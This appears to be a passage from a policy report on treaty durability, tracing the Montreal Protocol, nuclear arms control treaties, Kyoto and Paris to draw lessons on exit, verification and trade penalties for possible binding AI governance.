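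The Kigali Amendment extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and HCFCs in air conditioners and refrigerators as the protocol phased those out. HFCs contain no chlorine and don't damage the ozone layer, but some warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Industrialised countries must cut them by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, have until 2045 to cut them by 80%, while India and some others have until 2047 to cut them by 85%.

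Because Kigali was an amendment, it binds only the parties that ratify it. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had done so, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. That is a good result after ten years, but an adjustment would have bound all 198 in less than a year.

### The panels

Article 6 requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years, using the advice of three expert panels. The scientific panel measures the chemicals and the ozone layer. Another panel covers the effects of ultraviolet light on health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, works out which uses of a chemical have a replacement and how much switching would cost.

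The technology panel has probably done the most to make the adjustments possible. A government that wants to end the use of a solvent by a certain date needs to know whether factories can do without it, and the people who know usually work in the industry. Many of them serve on the panel as individual experts. This creates a conflict of interest, but it also makes it harder for a company to claim that no substitute exists when its competitors' engineers are already using one.

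The treaty sets the timing of the reviews, so a government that wants tighter limits doesn't first have to persuade the others to look at the evidence. The parties still decide whether to act on it.

### Trade restrictions and leaving the treaty

Under Article 4, parties must ban trade in controlled chemicals with states outside the protocol. They also had to ban certain products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, from being imported from those states. A state that hasn't joined can avoid the restrictions if it shows that it meets the same limits.

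Suppose a country stayed out of the protocol in 1990 to keep making cheap CFC refrigerators. It could sell them at home but not to member states, and it would have to make all its own CFCs or buy them from other non-members. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer markets and suppliers, so staying out became less attractive. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade restrictions were central to the protocol's success. Without them, factories could have moved to non-member countries and sold their products back to members.

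The restrictions also discourage withdrawal. Article 19 lets a party leave on a year's notice without giving reasons, but no party has ever left. A country that did would become a non-party, and the remaining parties would have to apply the trade bans to it.

For HFCs, the corresponding trade restrictions don't begin until 2033. The 22 countries that haven't ratified the Kigali Amendment therefore lose little by waiting.

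### Time and money for developing countries

Article 5 originally gave developing countries ten extra years to meet the limits if they used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person a year. Most used far less, but China and India were planning to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes. Both refused to join in 1987 because they thought rich countries, which had caused the problem, should pay for poorer ones to switch to more expensive substitutes.

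The parties agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, under a rewritten Article 10. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra cost compared with carrying on as before. If a factory has to spend $2 million on new equipment to make foam without CFC-11, but the new process saves it $300,000, the fund would cover about $1.7 million. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries run the fund, and any decision put to a vote needs a majority in each group, so donors can't pass one alone.

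From July 1999, developing countries could use no more CFC-11 each year than their average for 1995 to 1997. They had to cut their use to 50% below that average by 2005 and 85% below it by 2007. They had to stop using CFC-11 by 2010, 14 years after the deadline for industrialised countries.

### What happens when a country breaks the rules

Each party reports its production, imports and exports of controlled chemicals to the secretariat every year. Article 8 required the parties to design a procedure for handling breaches, and they adopted the final version in 1992. An Implementation Committee of ten countries examines each case, including those in which a country reports itself. It usually asks the government for a plan with dates and sends recommendations to the full meeting of the parties. The parties can offer help, issue a warning or suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including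 its right to trade in controlled chemicals as a member.

Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 it announced that it couldn't end its use of CFCs by 1996 because its economy had collapsed after the breakup of the Soviet Union. The parties accepted a slower timetable, restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals and recommended international funding for the phase-out. Other governments later paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. Russia stayed in the treaty and complied almost five years late.

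The procedure is still in regular use. In November 2025 the parties adopted all nine decisions the committee had proposed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

### The results

The protocol has ended 99.5% of the use of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The Earth.Org article gives 98%. Neither figure covers HFCs, or the CFCs still leaking from old refrigerators and insulation. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

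The atmosphere is recovering more slowly because the chemicals last so long. Since about 2000, their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projects that if countries keep to their current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

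The scientific panel's 2026 assessment may change these dates. Its executive summary is already out, and the full report is due at the end of the year (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). News coverage in November put the end of the Antarctic ozone hole in the 2070s.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest since the early 1990s, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to the weather, mainly an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the Antarctic. At its largest, the hole covered 10.5 million square miles. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, said it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting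 chemicals had been at their 2000 levels, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

An earlier study, *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (Newman and colleagues, 2009), assumed that production would grow by 3% a year without controls. In its model, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The UN Environment Programme says the protocol will be preventing about 2 million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030 (EIN Presswire's *Protecting the ozone layer for people, nature and climate stability*).

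These figures compare the protocol with a world in which nobody acts, even as skin cancer rates rise sharply. Some governments would surely have responded, so the protocol's own effect is smaller than the modelled figures suggest, though still likely to be very large.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Every country was supposed to stop making CFC-11 for ordinary uses by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006, so the concentration of CFC-11 in the air should have kept falling steadily. In *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that the concentration fell only about half as fast after 2012 as it had in the previous decade.

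Leaks from old foam and equipment could not easily explain this, because they would have had to increase suddenly, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25%. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a source in the north. At a station in Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

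The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers. In July 2018 the group reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

The following year, Matt Rigby and colleagues published *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2019), which attributed at least 40% to 60% of the global rise to eastern China. They combined measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma with weather models that traced where the air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has firmly located the rest of the global rise, partly because many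 other industrial regions are too far from any monitoring station.

China inspected foam factories and prosecuted some offenders. *A Decline in Global CFC-11 Emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka et al., 2021) reported that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008–2012. A companion study led by Sunyoung Park found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level. But the illegal producers had put between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 into foam and other products, and it will leak out over decades.

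The breach had lasted about five years by the time the evidence was public, although the response was then fast and the episode is often described as a success. The protocol has no inspectors, and its compliance procedure starts from figures that governments report themselves. China had reported almost no production, and the parties never formally found it in breach. Scientists detected the problem using monitoring networks funded mostly by national governments, and they could trace it to eastern China because two stations happened to be downwind.

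A similar problem with HFC-23 remains unsolved. Factories produce this very strong greenhouse gas as a by-product of making an HCFC, and the amount in the atmosphere implies much higher emissions than countries report. In November 2026 the parties encouraged governments to share atmospheric data voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis. They discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, especially in the global South, but couldn't agree on how to run them.

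### Was the ozone problem easy?

Sceptics think the protocol lasted because it required so little. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few producers to regulate. Substitutes were being developed, and DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits by 1987. The United States, the biggest consumer, had good reasons to act even if no other country did.

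Barrett reproduces 1988 estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency. If the United States alone had carried out the protocol's cuts, it would have gained benefits worth $1,363 billion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion, or about one sixty-fifth of the benefits. If other countries had joined in, the American benefits would have risen to $3,575 billion at the same cost. A country facing these figures doesn't need a treaty to make it cut its own emissions.

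James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found some support for this in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997). In the late 1980s, before most of the treaty's limits applied, many countries had already cut CFC emissions by more than it required, and the pattern of cuts fitted what each country would have done in its own interest. This suggests that the early protocol mainly formalized what governments already intended to do.

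The strongest reply is Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), which argues that many of the substitutes became available because of the regulations, and that the expert panels helped spread them. In the mid-1980s, electronics companies regarded CFC-113 as almost indispensable for cleaning circuit boards. Once they had a deadline, engineers developed water-based cleaning and ways of soldering that needed no cleaning, and some of these methods turned out to be cheaper. If governments had waited for substitutes before setting limits, they might have waited a long time.

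The American estimates also support the case for a treaty, since about 62% of the $3,575 billion in benefits depended on other countries' cuts. Murdoch and Sandler's evidence comes from the first few years and can't explain why China and India later gave up CFCs, since they had much less money and much more demand still to come. They joined the treaty after other governments offered to pay and restricted trade with countries outside it.

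The sceptics are right that American self-interest and the small number of producers made a first agreement much easier to reach than it would be for most international problems. They are less convincing about the decades since, when the parties brought in nearly every country and moved on to chemicals with more users and less obvious substitutes. The problem got easier over time partly because of the treaty.

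### The Kigali meeting and American money

The parties returned to Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026, ten years after adopting the Kigali Amendment there. The main dispute was over how much to put into the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029. The technology panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. The parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years.

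The total is at most 57% of what the panel thought necessary. It is also 28% below the record $965 million for 2024–2026 reported in KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat nevertheless calls the support "adequate". At the 2025 meeting, the United States said repeatedly that the last round was too large and that the fund would probably approve spending of little more than half of it (Environmental Investigation Agency). The $335 million left over supports this view, although unspent money can also mean that projects are slow to start.

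American support had already weakened. In July 2025 Congress approved President Trump's request to take back about $9 billion in spending, including tens of millions of dollars connected with the protocol, mostly for the fund (E&E News, *Congress puts Montreal Protocol funding on the chopping block*). A House bill that month would have ended all American funding for the protocol in the next financial year (Davidson, 2025, *House bill for State Department funding guts climate programs*). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Latest rescissions bill finally kills spending on 1987 Montreal Protocol* argues that the funding should stop because the United States ended its own CFC production in 1996 and the treaty has achieved its original goals. This argument omits the HCFCs that developing countries are still phasing out and the HFCs that the parties added later.

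The United States hasn't left the protocol, and in 2025 the White House still wanted to fund the domestic programmes that carry it out. E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol* described withdrawal as unlikely, partly because it could hurt American businesses. If the United States kept its usual share of 22%, it would owe about $79 million of the new money for 2027–2029, but the fund can't force any country to pay.

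A shortfall could weaken the legal obligations too. The parties acknowledged in Article 5, as amended in London, that developing countries' ability to comply depends on receiving the promised money and technology. A country that has done everything practicable can notify the secretariat that it can't meet its limits because the support was inadequate. The other parties then have to consider the case at their next meeting, and until they do, nobody can use the non-compliance procedure against it.

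## Nuclear and climate agreements that ended or lost members

The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol are both still in force, so comparing AI governance measures with them alone creates a selection problem. Features they share may also have been common in treaties that failed. Both let members leave on notice, for example, but so did several treaties that have since collapsed.

Which treaties seem durable also depends on the date of the comparison. In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin jointly called the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a "cornerstone of strategic stability". It had been in force for more than 27 years, and a study of durable treaties written that summer would probably have included it, but the United States gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001.

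### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 to limit defences against each other's long-range missiles. Each country relied on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so a defence built by one could lead the other to build more warheads. For example, if a country wants 200 warheads to get through and its rival builds a defence that stops half of them, the country needs 400. If it builds them, the rival needs a bigger defence.

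The treaty banned any defence of a whole country. Each side could have 100 interceptors (missiles that destroy incoming warheads) at each of two sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. Neither side could test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite, without inspections on the ground. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests.

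The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived at least one serious breach. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, arguing that it stopped the country from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue states". Technical change contributed to the decision. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and American engineers were learning to destroy a warhead by hitting it directly, without a nuclear explosion. But President Bill Clinton had much the same technology and intelligence in September 2000, when he stayed in the treaty and postponed deployment after two of three interception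 tests had failed. The main changes over the next fifteen months were the new president, whose party had wanted missile defences since the 1980s, and the national mood after the attacks of 11 September.

The United States has since deployed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles. The treaty allowed 100 interceptors, but it would have banned these because they are meant to protect the whole country.

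The withdrawal also ended START II. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts that the agreement, signed in 1993, would have eliminated land-based missiles with several warheads, but it never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002. Russia did so the day after the American withdrawal became final.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under mutual inspection. The inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty, because the banned missiles were gone.

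In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile that broke the ban. In 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, described how he thought Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty let a country test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Coats said Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then over shorter distances from a truck. Each kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they produced a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia said the missile's range was only 480 km. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles.

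The treaty defined missiles by how they were launched, which had become less useful as cruise missiles became easier to move from ships to trucks. Another problem was that China had never joined. The head of American forces in the Pacific told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a party.

President Obama responded to the Russian missile by staying in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and pressing Russia to comply. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August, after 31 years. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia said for several years that it wouldn't deploy such missiles unless the United States did, then dropped that promise in August 2025.

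Unlike the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had probably already failed in part before any party withdrew, since Russia had deployed the disputed missile. If the missile did violate the treaty, as the United States alleged, the American withdrawal ended a rule that was restraining only one of its two main parties.

### New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, far more checking than the previous treaty had required. But inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, though he said Russia would keep to the limits.

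New START expired on 5 February 2026 without either party withdrawing. Its original term was ten years, and the US and Russian presidents could extend it only once, by up to five years. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin did so in 2021, two days before it would have expired. Keeping its limits binding after 2026 would have required a new agreement, and a new treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. In 1995, by contrast, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could choose how long to extend it but couldn't let it lapse.

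Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but says it got no reply (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Trump administration wants to include China, which refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia wants British and French weapons taken into account. Talks on a replacement may therefore involve five governments instead of two.

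Blinova (2026) reports in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article from a Russian state outlet, that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that they should reduce nuclear risks. A statement like that doesn't limit any weapons.

Technical change mattered less here than the war in Ukraine and the growth of China's arsenal. Russia had developed a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile that New START didn't cover. Putin had presented both in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences, so the end of the ABM Treaty had helped make New START less complete. But the warheads it did cover still posed most of the danger, and both countries could still count them.

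### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. It set no targets for developing countries, which was the US Senate's main objection. Five months before the protocol was adopted, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement without such targets. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

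A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, so one that emitted 10 million tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 13 million. But each country negotiated its own target for the next period and could ask for an easier one, refuse to take one, or leave.

Canada announced in December 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended. A Liberal government had ratified the protocol in 2002 and promised to cut emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it, partly because oil production had grown. When announcing the withdrawal, the Conservative environment minister said that buying enough foreign emission credits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. Parliament had passed a law in 2007 requiring the government to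 meet the target, but the government largely ignored it, the courts declined to enforce it, and a new Conservative majority repealed it in 2012.

*Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) dates the Kyoto Protocol's collapse to 2012, which is a little too simple because the European Union, Australia and others took on targets for 2013–2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand didn't, and the countries that did produced less than 15% of the world's emissions. The second round needed 144 ratifications to take effect, and it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day it ended. The protocol is still legally in force, with 192 parties and no current targets.

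*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that stayed in the protocol and took full part met their first targets, though nine had to use emission credits from elsewhere. The collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe after 1990 made the targets much easier to meet.

The protocol's coverage became outdated much as a fixed compute threshold does, though more because of economic growth than new technology. It relied on a 1992 list of industrialised countries that did not include China, which became the world's largest emitter in the mid-2000s.

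### The Paris Agreement and the climate convention

The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement tried to avoid Kyoto's problems by letting every country choose its own target. Countries must submit a new target every five years and report on their progress, but they are not legally required to meet their targets. At the last minute, American negotiators insisted on changing one "shall" to "should", so that developed countries would have no binding duty to set economy-wide targets. This allowed President Barack Obama to join, and his successor to leave, without a Senate vote.

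A country can give notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement only after three years as a party, and must then wait another year to leave. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, but the withdrawal took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and according to 21st Century Chronicle, the United States became a party again on 19 February 2021, 107 days after its first exit.

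The second American exit from the Paris Agreement was faster because the three years had already passed. The United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025) records that Trump's government gave notice on 27 January 2025 and that the withdrawal would take effect a year later. The agreement's withdrawal clause guarantees four years of membership, which covers one presidential term at most. No other country has left (ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*). Technical change had little to do with either American exit. If anything, it made the agreement's goals easier to meet, because solar panels and batteries became much cheaper in these years.

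On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered a withdrawal from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which Kyoto and Paris depend. The United States notified the UN on 27 February and will remain a party until 27 February 2027 (United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026)). According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, the United States is the only country ever to announce that it wants to leave.

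Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg (2026) point out in *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* that the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change doesn't require the United States to cut emissions. They also note that it is unclear whether a president can withdraw unilaterally, because the Senate approved the convention in 1992, though the Republican majority in Congress would presumably have supported Trump anyway.

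This exit may be harder to undo than the one from the Paris Agreement. Only members of the convention can join that agreement (EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026)), so a future president would have to rejoin both. Some lawyers think the Senate's 1992 vote would still be enough, while others think the Senate would have to approve the convention again by a two-thirds majority (Sengupta, in *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?*).

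### What the United States left, and what it didn't

The January order covered 66 bodies, which the administration accused of wasting money and promoting "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026)). The White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* lists them all. Neither the Montreal Protocol nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty is on the list, although the memorandum says the review of other agreements is continuing.

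| Agreement or body | American position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Left on 27 January 2026 |
| UN climate convention | Leaves on 27 February 2027 |
| Scientific panels on climate change and on biodiversity | Ordered to leave in January 2026 |
| International Renewable Energy Agency, International Union for Conservation of Nature, International Tropical Timber Organization | Ordered to leave in January 2026 |
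| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Ordered to leave in January 2026 |
| New START | Expired on 5 February 2026 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency | Still a member |
| Montreal Protocol and Kigali Amendment | Still a member, though Congress has stopped payments to the Multilateral Fund |

The United States therefore did not withdraw from any nuclear treaty in these two years, although it let one expire. It also remained active in the Montreal Protocol. At a meeting in Bangkok in July 2026, its delegates questioned the technology panel's cost estimates, calling them "maximalist", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

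American membership of the Kigali Amendment is better protected at home than membership of the Paris Agreement was. In 2020 Trump signed a law requiring the same cut in hydrofluorocarbons as the amendment, and in 2022 the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27. But the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in October 2025 to loosen the rules and deadlines for air conditioning and food refrigeration, and in May 2026 to exempt refrigerated transport from some leak rules (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*). If the agency adopts these proposals, the United States will weaken its rules while remaining in the amendment.

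Trump was deciding about both the Montreal Protocol and the climate convention in the same year, but he left only the convention. Each treaty has 198 parties and a one-year notice period, and the Senate approved both, so these features can't explain the difference. Heavier obligations can't explain it either, since the convention requires less than the Montreal Protocol's Kigali Amendment does.

Leaving the Montreal Protocol could cost American companies money because of its trade bans, whereas the climate convention has no trade restrictions. In November 2025 the parties to the protocol suspended a member's trading rights for the first time, barring trade in hydrochlorofluorocarbons with North Korea. *Global Climate Policy Durability* reports that American companies want to keep their access to foreign markets and that many already make the newer chemicals. A president would also gain less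 by leaving the Kigali Amendment, because the 2020 law would still require companies to make the cuts.

Hydrofluorocarbons also come from a small industry and have substitutes, while fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy. Trade restrictions might therefore not have kept the United States in the Paris Agreement under Trump, and governments might never have agreed to them.

### The seven treaties compared

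| Treaty | Parties | Exit clause | Expiry date | How members can change it | Inspection | Cost to outsiders | Legal basis in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile | 2 | 6 months, with reasons | None | Amendment, used once | Satellites only | None | Senate approval |
| INF | 2 at signing | 6 months, with reasons | None | Amendment | On site until 2001 | None | Senate approval |
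| New START | 2 | 3 months, with reasons | 2021, extended to 2026 | Amendment; joint commission for technical details | Up to 18 a year, none after early 2020 | None | Senate approval |
| Kyoto | 192 | 1 year, after 3 years as a party | Targets ended in 2012 and 2020 | Ratification for each new round of targets | Experts review national reports | None | Never ratified |
| Paris | 194 | 1 year, after 3 years as a party | None | Each country sets its own new target | Experts review national reports | None | President's decision |
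| Non-Proliferation | 191 | 3 months, with reasons | None since 1995 | Never amended; separate arrangements | International inspectors | Limits on nuclear imports | Senate approval and a statute on nuclear exports |
| Montreal | 198 | 1 year, after 4 years under the first controls | None | Adjustments bind everyone | None; governments report | Trade bans | Senate approval and statutes |

The two surviving agreements, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, differ most clearly from the other five in that they put countries outside them at a disadvantage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does this unevenly, since the supplier countries gave India an exemption in 2008 even though it hadn't joined. American statutes also support both agreements, but a government can ignore a statute and then repeal it, as Canada did with its Kyoto statute.

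Inspections, notice periods and ease of adjustment don't separate the agreements that lasted from the others. New START had intrusive inspections, whereas the Montreal Protocol has none. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and New START share the shortest notice period in the table. Easy adjustment probably helped the Montreal Protocol, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longer without it. A large membership didn't save Kyoto's targets, but it does prevent one type of collapse. A treaty between two countries ends when either leaves, whereas the Paris Agreement continues without the United States.

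The table doesn't show how much each treaty required of its most powerful member, the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States keep its nuclear weapons while restricting nearly everyone else, and the Montreal Protocol required it to give up chemicals that its companies could replace. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty blocked a missile defence that many American politicians wanted, and Kyoto would have required changes to the whole energy system. These differences explain the pattern about as well as the disadvantages to outsiders do, but they don't explain the US exit from the climate convention, which required little of it.

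Seven cases are too few to show which explanation is right. If a feature has no effect on survival but is present in exactly two of the seven treaties, it has a 1 in 21 chance of matching the two survivors, because there are 21 ways to choose two treaties from seven. With seven such features, all independent, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (20/21)⁷, or about 29%.

The cases also aren't independent. American decisions ended or weakened most of the five, and the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty contributed to later disputes over nuclear weapons. A change of government in Washington could therefore affect several of the agreements in the table at once, including the two that have lasted.

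## What a binding treaty adds to a voluntary commitment

All seven of these agreements were legally binding, but five still ended or lost members, so legal force alone can't explain why the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol lasted. It may still help by making a commitment slower or harder to abandon.

Many binding treaties have no exact wording, inspectors or punishment for offenders, while some voluntary schemes have all three. People who want binding rules for AI often want these features as well.

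### Four parts of a commitment

A commitment is legally binding if breaking it also breaks the law. It is precise if the text makes clear what counts as a breach. Outside verification means that someone other than the committing party checks whether that party is complying. A penalty is a loss that others impose for a breach.

The Biological Weapons Convention is binding but has no inspectors and no penalties of its own. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States rejected a proposed verification system, partly to protect companies' trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention has both inspectors and penalties. After Syria used chemical weapons and obstructed the inspectors, the other members suspended some of its rights, but only in 2021,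 eight years after Syria's deadliest chemical attack.

The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003 to keep rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds, is not a treaty, but its members can still penalize a government that breaks the rules. Members certify their rough diamonds, trade them only with each other and accept review visits. In 2004 they removed the Republic of Congo after a visit found that it was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for. The country lost its legal access to most of the world market.

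The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was also a political agreement rather than a treaty. It set precise limits, allowing Iran to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors checked whether Iran complied, and a separate, binding Security Council resolution allowed UN sanctions to return if it didn't. The United States left in 2018 although, according to Wasil and colleagues, the inspectors were still finding that Iran complied. Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions increased. Verification worked, but it couldn't stop a government from leaving a deal it no longer wanted.

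| Commitment | Binding in law? | Precise? | Outside verification | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Partly | None | None of its own |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes | International inspectors | Loss of rights, referral to the UN |
| Paris Agreement targets | Only the duty to set and report them | Varies by country | Experts review national reports | None |
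| Kimberley Process | No | Yes | Visits by other members | Loss of trade with members |
| Iran nuclear deal | No | Yes | International inspectors | Return of sanctions |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a worldwide halt to the largest training runs, similarly separates rules, enforcement and verification. It compares the rules to a tax code, enforcement to employers withholding tax from wages, and verification to a later audit. Without audits, the tax code would still be law, but many people would pay less tax.

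### How legal form slows reversal

Most international organisations make members wait six months to a year to leave after announcing their withdrawal, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). That leaves time to bargain. In 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, whose rules determine what postal services pay each other for delivering foreign mail. He cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended, after securing lower costs for the United States.

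An election during the notice period can also stop a withdrawal. Trump gave notice to the World Health Organization in July 2020, and Joe Biden cancelled it the following January. But when Trump gave notice again in January 2025, he had a four-year term ahead of him and didn't change his mind, so the United States left a year later.

Some treaties also restrict when a state can withdraw. A state that renounces the Geneva Conventions during a war generally remains bound until there is peace. Arms control treaties often require a state to explain why it is leaving, but Helfer (2005) points out in *Exiting Treaties* that the departing state decides whether its reasons are good enough.

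Domestic law usually makes a treaty harder to join than to leave. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but *Rejoining Treaties* finds that historical practice supports the president's power to withdraw alone. In *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, Helfer says that governments elsewhere usually leave by executive decision too. In one exception, a South African court ruled in 2017 that the government couldn't leave the International Criminal Court without Parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice of withdrawal.

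A national law that implements a treaty's requirements can remain in force after the country withdraws from the treaty. The American law on hydrofluorocarbons, for example, would still apply if the United States left the Montreal Protocol. Such a law has little effect, however, if the government ignores it, as Canada's government did with its Kyoto statute.

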